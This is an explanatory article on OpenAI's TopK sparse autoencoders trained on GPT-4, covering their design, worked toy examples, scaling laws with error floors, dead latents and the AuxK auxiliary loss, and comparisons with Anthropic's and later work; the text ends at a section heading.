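# OpenAI's TopK sparse autoencoders on GPT-4: the 16-million-latent run and its scaling laws

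## Sparse autoencoders and the GPT-4 experiment

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rebuilds each snapshot of that activity using a few units from a very large set, and researchers hope that each unit will mean something to a person. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, published in June 2024, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained SAEs on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. The largest SAE had 16 million units. They published a conference version under the same title in 2025.

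The team found that reconstruction error fell smoothly as the SAEs grew, and they fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, to the curves. If the error keeps falling as SAEs get wider, a wide enough SAE might capture everything GPT-4 represents. Whether the scaling laws support that inference depends a good deal on what the error measures and what "everything" means.

### Activations, neurons and features

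A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a list of numbers for each token, and every layer of the network computes an update from that list and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A copy of one token's list, taken after a given layer, is an activation vector. The vector has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with public weights. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trains on billions of these vectors, all from the same place in the same model (the subject model).

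Interpreting an activation vector one number at a time works badly, and so does interpreting neurons, the individual units inside the layers, one at a time. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the post that announced the work, describes activations with unpredictable patterns that seem to represent many concepts at once. The activations are also dense, meaning that all of them are active on every input, while any passage of text involves only a small fraction of the concepts a person could name.

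The standard explanation is superposition. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for vastly more that are *nearly* at right angles. A model can therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction, with small overlaps between them, as long as only a few concepts come up at a time. On this account, those directions don't line up with the neurons, so any single neuron picks up a little of many concepts and its activity looks jumbled.

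Here, a feature is a property that the subject model itself represents in this way. An SAE is meant to recover the features' directions from the activations alone, without labels. This assumes that features are directions, each either absent or present to some degree. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, one of the paper's authors wrote that SAEs might not efficiently capture every kind of information, and gave the example of circular features, whose values run in a loop, like the days of the week.

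### How a TopK autoencoder works

Write $x$ for an activation vector with $d$ entries, and $n$ for the number of units in the SAE. These units are the latents, and $n$ is the SAE's width. It is usually much larger than $d$. The SAE that Gao and colleagues used consists of two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}))$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

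The encoder first subtracts $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, a learned offset initialized to the geometric median (a kind of average) of a sample of activations. Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is one latent's reading direction. Its dot product with the shifted vector is the latent's score, which is high when the vector points in a similar direction. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is one latent's writing direction. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the writing directions of the latents TopK kept, each multiplied by its score, plus the offset. Gao and colleagues initialized each latent's reading and writing directions to be parallel, but let them diverge during training.

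In a toy example with $d = 3$, $n = 6$ and $k = 2$, the six latents point in the positive and negative directions along each of the three axes, and each latent's reading and writing directions are identical. Subtracting the offset (0.2, 0.1, 0) from the activation vector (1.0, −0.4, 0.1) gives the encoder's input, (0.8, −0.5, 0.1).

| Latent | Direction | Score | After TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
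| 2 | (−1, 0, 0) | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 0) | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, −1) | −0.1 | 0 |

The decoder adds 0.8 times latent 1's direction, 0.5 times latent 4's direction and the offset, and gets (1.0, −0.4, 0). The first two entries are exact. The third should have been 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01.

Training repeats this reconstruction for billions of activation vectors, adjusting the matrices after each batch to reduce the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. Only the top $k$ latents contribute to each reconstruction, so this loss corrects only those latents. A latent that is never in the top $k$ would never improve from this loss alone, so the team added an auxiliary loss, AuxK, for latents that have stopped activating.

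In a TopK SAE, the experimenter sets the number of active latents per token (written $L_0$) directly by choosing $k$. Other kinds of SAE reach their sparsity indirectly, through a penalty on the activations, so $L_0$ has to be measured afterwards. With 16 million latents and $k = 32$, the average latent is active on one token in 500,000.

Setting $k$ directly is convenient, but nobody has a principle for choosing its value. The author in the forum thread wrote that the team didn't know which $k$ gives the best interpretability, and recommended training several autoencoders with different values. Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that using exactly $k$ latents for every token is probably suboptimal, and that it would be better to fix only the average number per token.

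To compare SAEs, the team used normalized mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared error divided by the error of a baseline that always predicts the mean activation. A score of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 1 means the SAE is no better than the baseline. In the toy case, if the offset is the mean activation, the baseline's squared error on that token is 0.64 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.90, so the normalized error is 0.01 / 0.90, or about 0.011. GPT-4's activations are much harder to reconstruct, and in the plots by Gao and colleagues, the normalized MSE of its SAEs ranges from a little above 0.2 to roughly 0.6.

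Such numbers may not be comparable across sources because the denominator can differ. The sample script in OpenAI's *Sparse autoencoders* (2024), the project's code repository, divides by the squared length of the activation vector instead of the baseline's error. The two denominators are equal only when the mean activation is zero.

### Latents and features

The team chose the autoencoder's width of 16 million latents, so that number doesn't measure how many features GPT-4 has, which is unknown. In its announcement, OpenAI called the latents features and counted "16 million features in GPT‑4".

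The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct GPT-4's activations using only $k$ latents at a time, and nothing in the loss measures whether a latent corresponds to a concept. The hope is that the latents that reconstruct best under this constraint will match the model's own features. This sometimes seems to work. One of the GPT-4 latents that OpenAI showed in the announcement responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. Other latents are harder to interpret. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer who tried OpenAI's online viewer on the day of the release, singled out latent 5140, which seemed to combine divine approval, patients telling a doctor what medicines they take, and news reaching the Admiralty. The latent may represent a single concept, perhaps reporting to a higher authority, or a mixture of several, and its contribution to the reconstruction doesn't show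 which.

Conversely, one feature could be spread over several latents, each covering some of the contexts where the feature occurs. So the number of latents is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of features found.

### Power laws and floors

The fitted curves have the form

$$y = \alpha x^{\beta} + e$$

where $y$ is the normalized MSE and $x$ is some measure of size, such as the number of latents or the training compute. The exponent $\beta$ is negative, so the term $\alpha x^{\beta}$ shrinks as $x$ grows. That term is the reducible error. The constant $e$ is the floor, or irreducible error, which the curve approaches and never goes below.

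As an invented example, let the floor be 0.2, $\alpha$ be 4 and $\beta$ be −0.25. An SAE with 10,000 latents then has an error of 0.6, of which 0.4 is reducible. Sixteen times as many latents (160,000) halve the reducible part and bring the error to 0.4. Another factor of sixteen brings it to 0.3, and another, at about 41 million latents, to 0.25. Each sixteenfold increase in width reduces the error by half as much as the one before.

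Small differences in the exponent can change that factor greatly. To halve the reducible error, $x$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/|\beta|}$, which is 4 for an exponent of −0.5, 16 for −0.25, and 1,024 for −0.1.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a power law without a floor is a straight line. A floor makes the line gradually flatten, but the bend can be slight over the range where anyone has data. Suppose, in the example above, that somebody had measured only the SAEs with 10,000 and 160,000 latents. A power law with no floor, and an exponent of about −0.15, passes through both points. At a trillion latents, the curve with a floor gives an error of 0.204, while the one without gives 0.04. More measurements in between make the curves easier to tell apart, but the experimenter still has to infer the floor from the shape of the curve, because no trained SAE reaches it.

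Gao and colleagues included an error floor in their scaling law because the fits were substantially worse without it. They had expected the error to approach zero, since an arbitrarily large autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly.

### Two meanings of "complete"

An SAE's dictionary is the full set of its latent directions. A "complete dictionary" can mean two things, and the scaling laws have very different implications for each.

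A dictionary is complete for reconstruction if the SAE rebuilds the activations with zero normalized MSE, and complete for features if it has a latent for every feature the subject model uses. The scaling laws measure only reconstruction, but in its announcement OpenAI wrote of getting close to full coverage of the concepts in a frontier model, which it thought might take billions or trillions of features.

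Neither kind of completeness guarantees the other. If we add a seventh latent to the toy SAE that points exactly along (0.8, −0.5, 0.1), it reconstructs the example perfectly, even with $k = 1$. With one such latent for every activation vector that occurs, the error is zero everywhere. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ can reconstruct perfectly if its latents are spread densely through the space, but that it would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Such an SAE amounts to a lookup table and tells us nothing about the model's concepts.

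The toy example also shows the opposite failure, where an error remains even though the dictionary contains the right direction. The 0.1 missing from the reconstruction lay along latent 5's direction, but TopK kept only two latents and latent 5 ranked third. On any token where more than $k$ features are present, an SAE with a latent for each of them will usually still leave an error. Unstructured noise in the activations would also add to the error without adding any features to find.

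So a falling error curve is at best indirect evidence about features. It could still be good evidence if, in practice, SAEs lower their error mostly by finding more of the model's features, but we can't tell from reconstruction error alone whether they do.

### The experiment

Gao and colleagues worked in OpenAI's Superalignment group, which studied how to keep control of AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led the group and coauthored the paper, but both had left OpenAI before it came out. Gabriel Goh suggested using TopK, an activation rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed for autoencoders in 2013, and Alec Radford suggested adding the floor to the scaling-law fits. OpenAI announced the work on June 6, 2024, and Gao and colleagues presented it at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in April 2025.

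The subject models were GPT-2 small and a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, ranging from GPT-4 itself down to a model with about a millionth of its pretraining compute. GPT-2 small was a test bed that needed little compute, and a large part of the evaluation ran only on it. Gao and colleagues noted that each result either looked qualitatively similar on GPT-2 small and GPT-4 or came from only one of them, so a reader interested in GPT-4 in particular has to check which model each plot covers.

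The team took activations from a single layer of each model, five sixths of the way through the network for the GPT-4 family and layer 8 of 12 for GPT-2 small. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that the model had already specialized in predicting the next token. Early attempts on GPT-2 small's last layer gave qualitatively worse results. The curves for GPT-4 therefore describe only one layer, and even a perfect dictionary for that layer would not describe the others.

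Before passing a vector to the SAE, the team subtracted the average of its entries from each entry and scaled the result to length one. This makes every token count equally. Without it, the first token of each text would carry far too much weight, because in most layers of GPT-2 small its residual stream vector is more than ten times as long as those at other positions.

Each text was only 64 tokens long, or a few sentences. The team found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and guessed that this is because the residual stream holds more features by then. If they are right, the SAEs would probably show a higher error on long documents. The team listed the context length among the limitations and said it may be too short to bring out GPT-4's most interesting behavior.

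The largest SAE had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. Most of the experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens (2,048 snippets). Earlier SAE work typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If the largest run also used 131,072-token batches, it made about 305,000 updates. On GPT-2 small, batch size hardly affected the final error of SAEs trained until they stopped improving. It does matter when compute is limited and training stops early.

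The largest run was too big to tune by trial and error, so the team searched for good learning rates on small SAEs and extrapolated the trend. The author in the forum thread recalled that by the time of the big run, the team had worked out how to scale all the relevant settings and felt "decently confident". The run worked, but the team ran out of compute before it converged. The 16-million-latent SAE therefore could not be one of the fully trained SAEs used to fit the scaling law for error against width.

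An SAE of this size is also a serious engineering problem. It has two matrices of $n \times d$ entries each. With GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, 16 million latents would mean about 25 billion weights, more than sixteen times the size of the full-size GPT-2, and GPT-4's vectors are surely longer. The weights do not fit on one processor, so the team split the latents into 512 shards, each of which computes the scores of its own latents. TopK needs the $k$ largest scores across all the shards, so the shards then exchange their highest-scoring candidates. The team capped how many candidates each shard could send to limit communication. Some standard ways of splitting up a large network distribute its layers across processors, which did not help because an SAE has so few layers.

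Most of the arithmetic in an SAE is multiplication by zero, so the team wrote their own GPU routines (kernels) to skip it. After TopK, only $k$ of the $n$ latents are nonzero, so the decoder needs only $k$ of its $n$ columns. The weight updates for the encoder and decoder can skip the zeros too. The encoder's forward pass can't, because the SAE has to score every latent to find the $k$ largest. In theory, skipping the zeros reduces compute by up to a factor of six. Gao and colleagues report that a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs at the largest sizes.

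### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published the training code, a full suite of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and an online viewer that shows passages of text where a given latent is active. The GPT-2 small SAEs cover many places in the model and are hosted on the interpretability site Neuronpedia. For instance, *0-RES_POST_128K-OAI* is a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the residual stream at the first layer, and *2-MLP_32K-OAI* has 32,768 latents for part of a later layer. Anyone can run GPT-2 small, collect activations, and train more SAEs of any width.

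For GPT-4, OpenAI released only a viewer. According to OpenAI's note on the viewer, quoted by Willison, it covers 65,536 latents, about 0.4 percent of the 16 million, and shows their activations on The Pile, a public collection of text, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. The weights of the GPT-4 SAEs do not appear in the announcement's list of releases or in the code repository's README, and in the paper OpenAI promises autoencoders only for open-source models. OpenAI also did not release GPT-4's activations or the smaller models in the GPT-4 family.

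Surprisingly, neither version of the paper nor the repository's README gives the value of $k$ for the 16-million-latent run. The GPT-4 SAEs used to fit the law for width and sparsity had values from 32 to 512, and the error depends heavily on $k$. Without it, outsiders can't work out what error the law predicts for the study's most famous SAE or compare that prediction with the result. They also can't refit the GPT-4 curves from raw data, try a different formula for the floor, or put error bars on the exponents, because only plots and the fitted coefficients are public.

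## Controlled comparisons: the TopK activation and the auxiliary loss for dead latents

A scaling law for SAEs depends on the training method as well as on the subject model. If the method distorts activations or leaves much of the dictionary unused, the error is too high, and the curve can flatten for reasons unrelated to GPT-4. Gao and colleagues ran experiments that changed one training choice at a time. The choices that most affect the scaling laws are the TopK activation function and the measures that keep latents in use.

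### TopK against other activation functions

Earlier SAEs for language models mostly used the ReLU activation, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. ReLU puts no limit on the number of active latents, so the training loss needs a penalty for activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The last term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser SAE.

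The team also tested two newer designs, Gated SAEs and ProLU. A Gated SAE uses one calculation to pick the active latents and another to set their strengths. ProLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Because a score jumps from zero to its full value when it crosses the threshold, the threshold has no usable gradient. ProLU comes in two variants, each with a different way of approximating a substitute gradient.

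The team tuned these baselines a fair amount. For ReLU on GPT-2 small, they tried four learning rates and five values of $\lambda$, and trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. They ran separate sweeps for the Gated and ProLU SAEs and trained those for six passes.

With the width fixed at 32,768 latents, TopK gave a lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same sparsity. Its lead over Gated is doubtful, because Gao and colleagues rank TopK best overall in the body of the paper but describe it as only "comparable to Gated" on error in the plot's caption. They also don't name the subject model in the caption. The errors of about 0.4 to 0.6 would fit GPT-4, whereas the GPT-2 small SAEs in a similar comparison have much lower errors.

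The team then held $L_0$ at 128 and varied the width. Only TopK can set $L_0$ to exactly 128, so for the other designs they interpolated between SAEs of different sparsity. TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's as the SAEs got wider, and the gap between them grew. Both designs were reconstructing the same activations, so the slope of a scaling curve depends on the SAE design as well as the subject model. A better method than TopK might produce an even steeper curve.

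TopK's advantage extends beyond reconstruction error, which the SAEs were trained to minimize. When the team replaced GPT-2 small's activations with reconstructions, the model's text predictions worsened less with TopK than with the other designs, even at equal reconstruction error. TopK also did better in a matching test on GPT-4, though the team had less confidence in those runs.

### Activation shrinkage

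ReLU's error is higher partly because of a side effect of the L1 penalty called shrinkage. The penalty grows with the size of each activation, so an SAE can lower its loss by making all its activations a little too small.

If a latent's direction has length one and the input has a component $a$ along it, the L1 loss for an activation $z$ is $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$. This is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if that is negative. In the toy example from the previous section, the positive scores were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the best activations under the L1 loss are 0.7, 0.4 and 0. The same two latents are active as under TopK, but the squared error is 0.03 instead of 0.01.

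To measure shrinkage in real SAEs, Gao and colleagues ran the encoder to find the active latents, then froze that selection and the decoder. They then adjusted the active latents' values by gradient descent, keeping them positive, to minimize reconstruction error. In the toy example, this would restore 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.8 and 0.5.

The adjustment raised activations on average in the ReLU SAEs, as it should if the L1 penalty had been shrinking them. The changes in the TopK SAEs were smaller and had no consistent direction, as expected without an L1 penalty.

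The adjustment lowered the error of both kinds of SAE but closed only part of the gap between them. The test held the active latents and the dictionary directions fixed, so the rest of TopK's advantage must come from a better choice of latents or better directions, though the test can't separate the two.

### Changing k after training

A TopK SAE works best near the $k$ it was trained with. The team changed the number of latents that TopK keeps in trained SAEs. Going slightly above the training value still lowered the error, but going further made it much worse. Gao and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to $k$. The harm to the subject model's predictions was milder.

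They found a repair, which they call Multi-TopK. It adds a second reconstruction loss with four times as many active latents and one eighth of the weight:

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \mathcal{L}(4k)/8$$

With this loss, keeping more than $k$ latents no longer ruins the reconstruction for any number the team tried, but the error at $k$ itself is slightly higher.

Multi-TopK also makes it possible to replace the fixed count after training with a fixed threshold, which lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. A threshold does worse than TopK on an ordinary TopK SAE once the average number of active latents exceeds the training $k$, but the two perform almost identically on a Multi-TopK SAE.

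Plotting error against $k$ for ordinary TopK SAEs therefore requires a separate training run for each value of $k$, so fitting the joint law for width and sparsity takes a lot of compute.

### Anthropic's replication

Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly of Anthropic repeated the comparison in the company's June 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes that Anthropic asks readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. TopK and Gated SAEs performed about equally well on error and sparsity, and both clearly beat the standard L1 design. Anthropic had spent less effort tuning them than its standard SAEs and had not implemented OpenAI's auxiliary loss. So TopK's advantage over L1 doesn't depend on that loss, and the near-tie between Gated and TopK looks real.

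Cunningham and Conerly also counted how often individual latents were active.

| SAE | $L_0$ | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, $k = 50$ | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK, $k = 20$ | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard L1 | 38 | 13 | 360 |

The TopK SAE with $k = 20$ had four times as many very common latents as the standard one, even though fewer of its latents were active per token. Anthropic had reason to be wary of very common latents. Its February 2024 *Circuits Updates* described replacing the L1 penalty with one that levels off for strong activations, to avoid shrinkage. This improved the trade-off between sparsity and performance, often by a wide margin, but made the latents much harder to interpret, which the team attributed to an excess of frequently active ones.

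TopK fared better. The two researchers scored 100 latents on how consistent and complex their activation patterns were, without knowing which SAE each came from, and found no discernible difference between designs. A sample that small could easily miss a modest difference. In a run with $k = 100$, they found dozens of latents that were active on more than a tenth of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable, and they concluded that it's better to aim for sparser SAEs.

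They also pointed out that a method that reduces shrinkage may lower the error a lot by making activations more accurate, without changing the dictionary's directions or finding new features. Gao and colleagues' adjustment test shows that this accounts for some, but not all, of the difference between ReLU and TopK.

### Dead latents and the auxiliary loss

The reconstruction loss trains only the latents that TopK keeps, because the others get no gradient. When a latent's activation is zero, a small change in its writing direction doesn't affect the reconstruction. Neither does a small change in its reading direction, as long as its score stays out of the top $k$.

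This is harmless on any one token, because nearly all latents are supposed to be inactive. But a latent that is inactive on every token can become active again only if something else changes, such as the SAE's offset or the scores of competing latents. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens, following a convention from Anthropic.

Before 2024 the usual cure was resampling, which stops at intervals and gives dead latents new weights, aimed at inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly. Anthropic then introduced ghost gradients, an extra loss that sends a training signal through a reconstruction built from the dead latents. OpenAI's auxiliary loss, AuxK, is a variant of that idea. For each token in a batch, it works as follows:

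1. Find the latents flagged as dead. With batches of 131,072 tokens, a latent gets the flag after about 76 batches without activating.
2. Calculate what the main reconstruction missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ dead latents with the highest scores and use them to build $\hat{e}$, a reconstruction of the error. The team set $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ to a power of two near half the length of the activation vector, which gave 512 for GPT-2 small.
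4. Add the squared miss to the main loss with a small weight $\alpha$, typically 1/32:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|_2^2$$

The dead latents now affect a loss, so they receive a gradient that turns them toward what the live latents fail to reconstruct. In the toy example, the error was (0, 0, 0.1). If latent 5 were dead, its direction (0, 0, 1) would reconstruct that error exactly. The latent would rejoin the main reconstruction when it ranked in the top two on some other token.

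The error shrinks as training proceeds, so the team normalized the auxiliary loss separately for each token. The loss adds only about 10 percent to the compute needed for training, because the most demanding step, scoring every latent, has already happened. Gao and colleagues found that the results weren't very sensitive to $k_{\mathrm{aux}}$ or $\alpha$. In large runs, the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN ("not a number", the output of an invalid calculation). The team set it to zero whenever that happened, because a NaN could have wrecked the run.

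The other remedy is to initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's reading and writing directions start out matched. This plausibly helps because a latent then activates on inputs it can reconstruct. With unrelated random directions, its first contributions would mostly add error, and training would tend to switch it off. Anthropic's February note gives a similar explanation for its own failed latents: they never learned a useful writing direction, and the gradient suppressed them whenever they activated.

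### How many latents stayed alive

The team tested both remedies, AuxK and the matched initialization, on GPT-2 small, using autoencoders with 2 million latents and $k = 32$. With neither remedy, up to 90 percent of the latents died. The two together accounted for most of the improvement. With either or both, the number of dead latents generally rose sharply early in training and then declined. In a smaller test with about 131,000 latents, the matched initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error.

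In the 16-million-latent run on GPT-4, 7 percent of the latents (about 1.2 million) were dead. Longer training might have reduced that number, since the run stopped before convergence.

Losing 7 percent of latents hardly affects a scaling law. If dead latents simply make an SAE narrower, then with the exponent of −0.25 from the previous section's invented example, losing 7 percent of latents raises the reducible error by about 2 percent, and losing 90 percent raises it by 78 percent. If the share of dead latents also grew with width, the measured curve would be shallower than the true one. AuxK and the matched initialization are therefore part of why OpenAI's curves look so clean.

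For contrast, Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million latents that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million were alive. OpenAI's SAE had less than half as many latents in total but more live ones, roughly 15 million. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the subject models and training recipes were different.

Latents can survive without TopK and AuxK. OpenAI's ReLU, Gated and ProLU baselines had about as few dead latents as its TopK SAEs, or fewer. On GPT-2 small, the team resampled dead latents in those baselines four times per run. On GPT-4, it instead raised the L1 penalty gradually at the start of training.

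Anthropic meanwhile moved away from ghost gradients. In February 2024 it reported a bug that had treated every latent as dead at the start of training, and fixing the bug made the results worse. Ghost gradients had helped a lot on one-layer models, but early experiments on larger ones showed little difference. Anthropic's March 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported that, after other fixes, several earlier interventions no longer brought meaningful improvements. By the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because fewer than 1 percent of its latents were dead at the end of training. The April training recipe also initialized the encoder as the decoder's transpose, and Anthropic had used it for SAEs with up to several million latents.

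### What makes latents die

These remedies came from trial and error, and researchers have since looked for the causes of dead latents. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) starts from the observation that the same SAE configuration left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but 72 percent dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

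Their explanation starts from the mean activation $\mu$. A latent with reading direction $w$ has the score

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

The first part is the same for every token, and only the second depends on the input. If the mean is large compared with the variation around it, the constant part determines which latents activate. Latents that point away from the mean have negative scores on every token, so ReLU sets them to zero. Latents that point only moderately toward it have positive scores, but better-aligned latents always score higher, so TopK never selects them. This happens at initialization.

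Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ holds the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. For randomly chosen reading directions, they derive the share of latents that start out dead for each reason:

$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right) \qquad P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

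Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$, and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 tokens. The TopK formula is accurate only when $\gamma$ is above about 3. ReLU leaves about one latent in 100,000 dead at $\gamma = 1$ and 30 percent dead at $\gamma = 8$. For TopK at $\gamma = 8$, with $k = 64$ and 8,192 latents, the formula gives 97 percent. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with latent deaths under ReLU and 0.89 with those under TopK.

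The fix is to start the SAE's offset at the center of the activations, which removes the constant part. OpenAI's SAEs already did this, and GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1, so a large mean is unlikely to be why 90 percent of latents died in OpenAI's test.

In the same work's synthetic experiments, AuxK mainly prevented further deaths. Latents that were merely outranked by others recovered at about the same speed with or without it. The activations of live latents gradually fall during training, and some latents die when their activations drop below zero. AuxK's gradient helps prevent that drop. It can't help a latent whose score is already negative on every token, because the auxiliary reconstruction also passes through a ReLU. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75 percent of latents died without treatment and about 25 percent with AuxK. Centering brought the figure close to zero.

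Latents may also die because the activations vary in only some of the available directions. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) studied the vectors that attention layers, which move information between tokens, add to the residual stream. They used effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the data occupies. It is high when the variation is spread evenly and low when a few directions dominate. The effective rank of attention outputs is around 60 percent of the full dimension, against roughly 90 percent for the residual stream. A latent that starts out pointing mostly into the unused dimensions will get low scores and may never activate.

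Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and measured the share of dead latents. These are their results for the middle layer:

| Activations | $k$ | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 32 | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Attention output | 64 | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.4% |
| Attention output | 128 | 15.1% | 25.6% | 37.1% |
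| Residual stream | 32 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| Residual stream | 64 | 1.7% | 8.0% | 18.8% |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

SAEs trained on attention outputs have more dead latents throughout the table, as the explanation predicts. But SAEs trained on the residual stream, which OpenAI used, also have many dead latents when they are wide and $k$ is small. OpenAI's test had a similar $k$ and about thirty times the width of the largest SAE in the table, so the 90 percent figure looks less surprising. Wang and colleagues call low dimensionality a key cause in their abstract, but acknowledge in their discussion that they have only a strong correlation and haven't established the mechanism.

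To reduce dead latents, they initialize the latents inside the part of the space that the activations occupy. On attention outputs, they found the 768 directions with the most variation, out of 4,096, and projected every latent's initial direction onto them. At a million latents this wasn't enough by itself, so they also replaced the standard optimizer, Adam, with SparseAdam. Adam moves each weight using a running average of past gradients, so it can keep pushing a latent in an outdated direction after the latent has stopped activating. SparseAdam updates only the weights that have a gradient at that step. Together, the changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87 percent to under 1 percent.

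### Live latents and useful latents

A low count of dead latents is only weak evidence of quality. A latent counts as alive if it activates once in 10 million tokens, whether or not it represents anything meaningful. At that rate, a latent would activate about 4,000 times over the 40 billion tokens of OpenAI's largest run.

Anthropic had already found many latents like this in its very wide early SAEs. Most latents in those SAEs were technically alive, but they fell into a cluster that activated extremely rarely and had no obvious interpretation. Gao and colleagues looked for a separate cluster of this kind in their own SAEs and didn't find one. The logarithms of their latents' activation rates roughly followed a bell curve. This rules out one known failure, but it doesn't show whether the rarest latents represent anything.

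The criterion could also count a latent for a real but very obscure topic as dead, because with 16 million latents and $k = 32$, a latent that activates 20 times less often than average is already at the cutoff. AuxK would then start training the misclassified latent on whatever the SAE currently gets wrong, possibly at the expense of what it had learned.

Because AuxK trains dead latents on leftover error, a revived latent may fit noise or small corrections. Wang and colleagues found some evidence of this on the middle layer's attention outputs. With 32,768 latents and $k = 50$, AuxK reduced the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 55, which nearly doubled the number of live latents. Normalized MSE fell only from 0.334 to 0.322, though doubling an SAE's width usually brings only a small gain.

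Their results on an earlier layer are harder to explain away. AuxK left 98 latents dead and reached an error of 0.298, while the subspace initialization left 5,308 dead, about a sixth of the dictionary, and still reached a lower error of 0.289. From 16,000 to 1 million latents, AuxK achieved the least reconstruction per live latent of the methods they compared.

Preventing dead latents can still help an SAE capture more meaningful concepts. Simon and colleagues checked which of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in their ESM3 SAEs. A centered SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 of them, and an uncentered one with 8,192 matched 73. Centering keeps latents responsive to the input from the start, whereas AuxK later trains dead latents on the error left by the other latents, which may be why the two remedies differ in quality. Nobody has run the same concept test on AuxK with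 GPT-4's activations.

### Whether AuxK is still standard

AuxK remains common for TopK SAEs, and researchers treat it as the baseline for new remedies. Wang and colleagues kept OpenAI's weight of 1/32 and settled on 512 auxiliary latents after trying several values. By contrast, the recipe in Anthropic's January 2025 *Circuits Updates* uses neither TopK nor AuxK. It gives each latent a learned threshold and adds a very small penalty on latents that don't fire, which Anthropic found "extremely helpful in reducing dead features". This penalty supplies a gradient whenever a latent is inactive, without waiting for 10 million tokens. Anthropic also sets each latent's starting bias so that about 10,000 latents are active on each input at first, which it considers important for avoiding dead latents. Anthropic had not tested all of these choices separately.

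Auxiliary losses don't always prevent dead latents, especially in very sparse SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, includes SAEs that apply TopK across a whole batch, which fixes only the average number of active latents per token. When that average was 15, dead latents accumulated despite the auxiliary loss. Many of them still fired, but too rarely to be counted as alive within the detection window. The benchmark's developers took this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

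*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) reports the same difficulty in an AI weather model. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with an auxiliary loss, but the sparser ones took much longer to recover their dead latents, and some never fully did. Among the sparser SAEs, adding latents had no measurable effect on the error. The researchers suggested that dead latents might be the reason, in which case the flat curve would reflect a training failure rather than a limit on what a larger dictionary could reconstruct.

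## The fitted curves: error against latent count, k and compute

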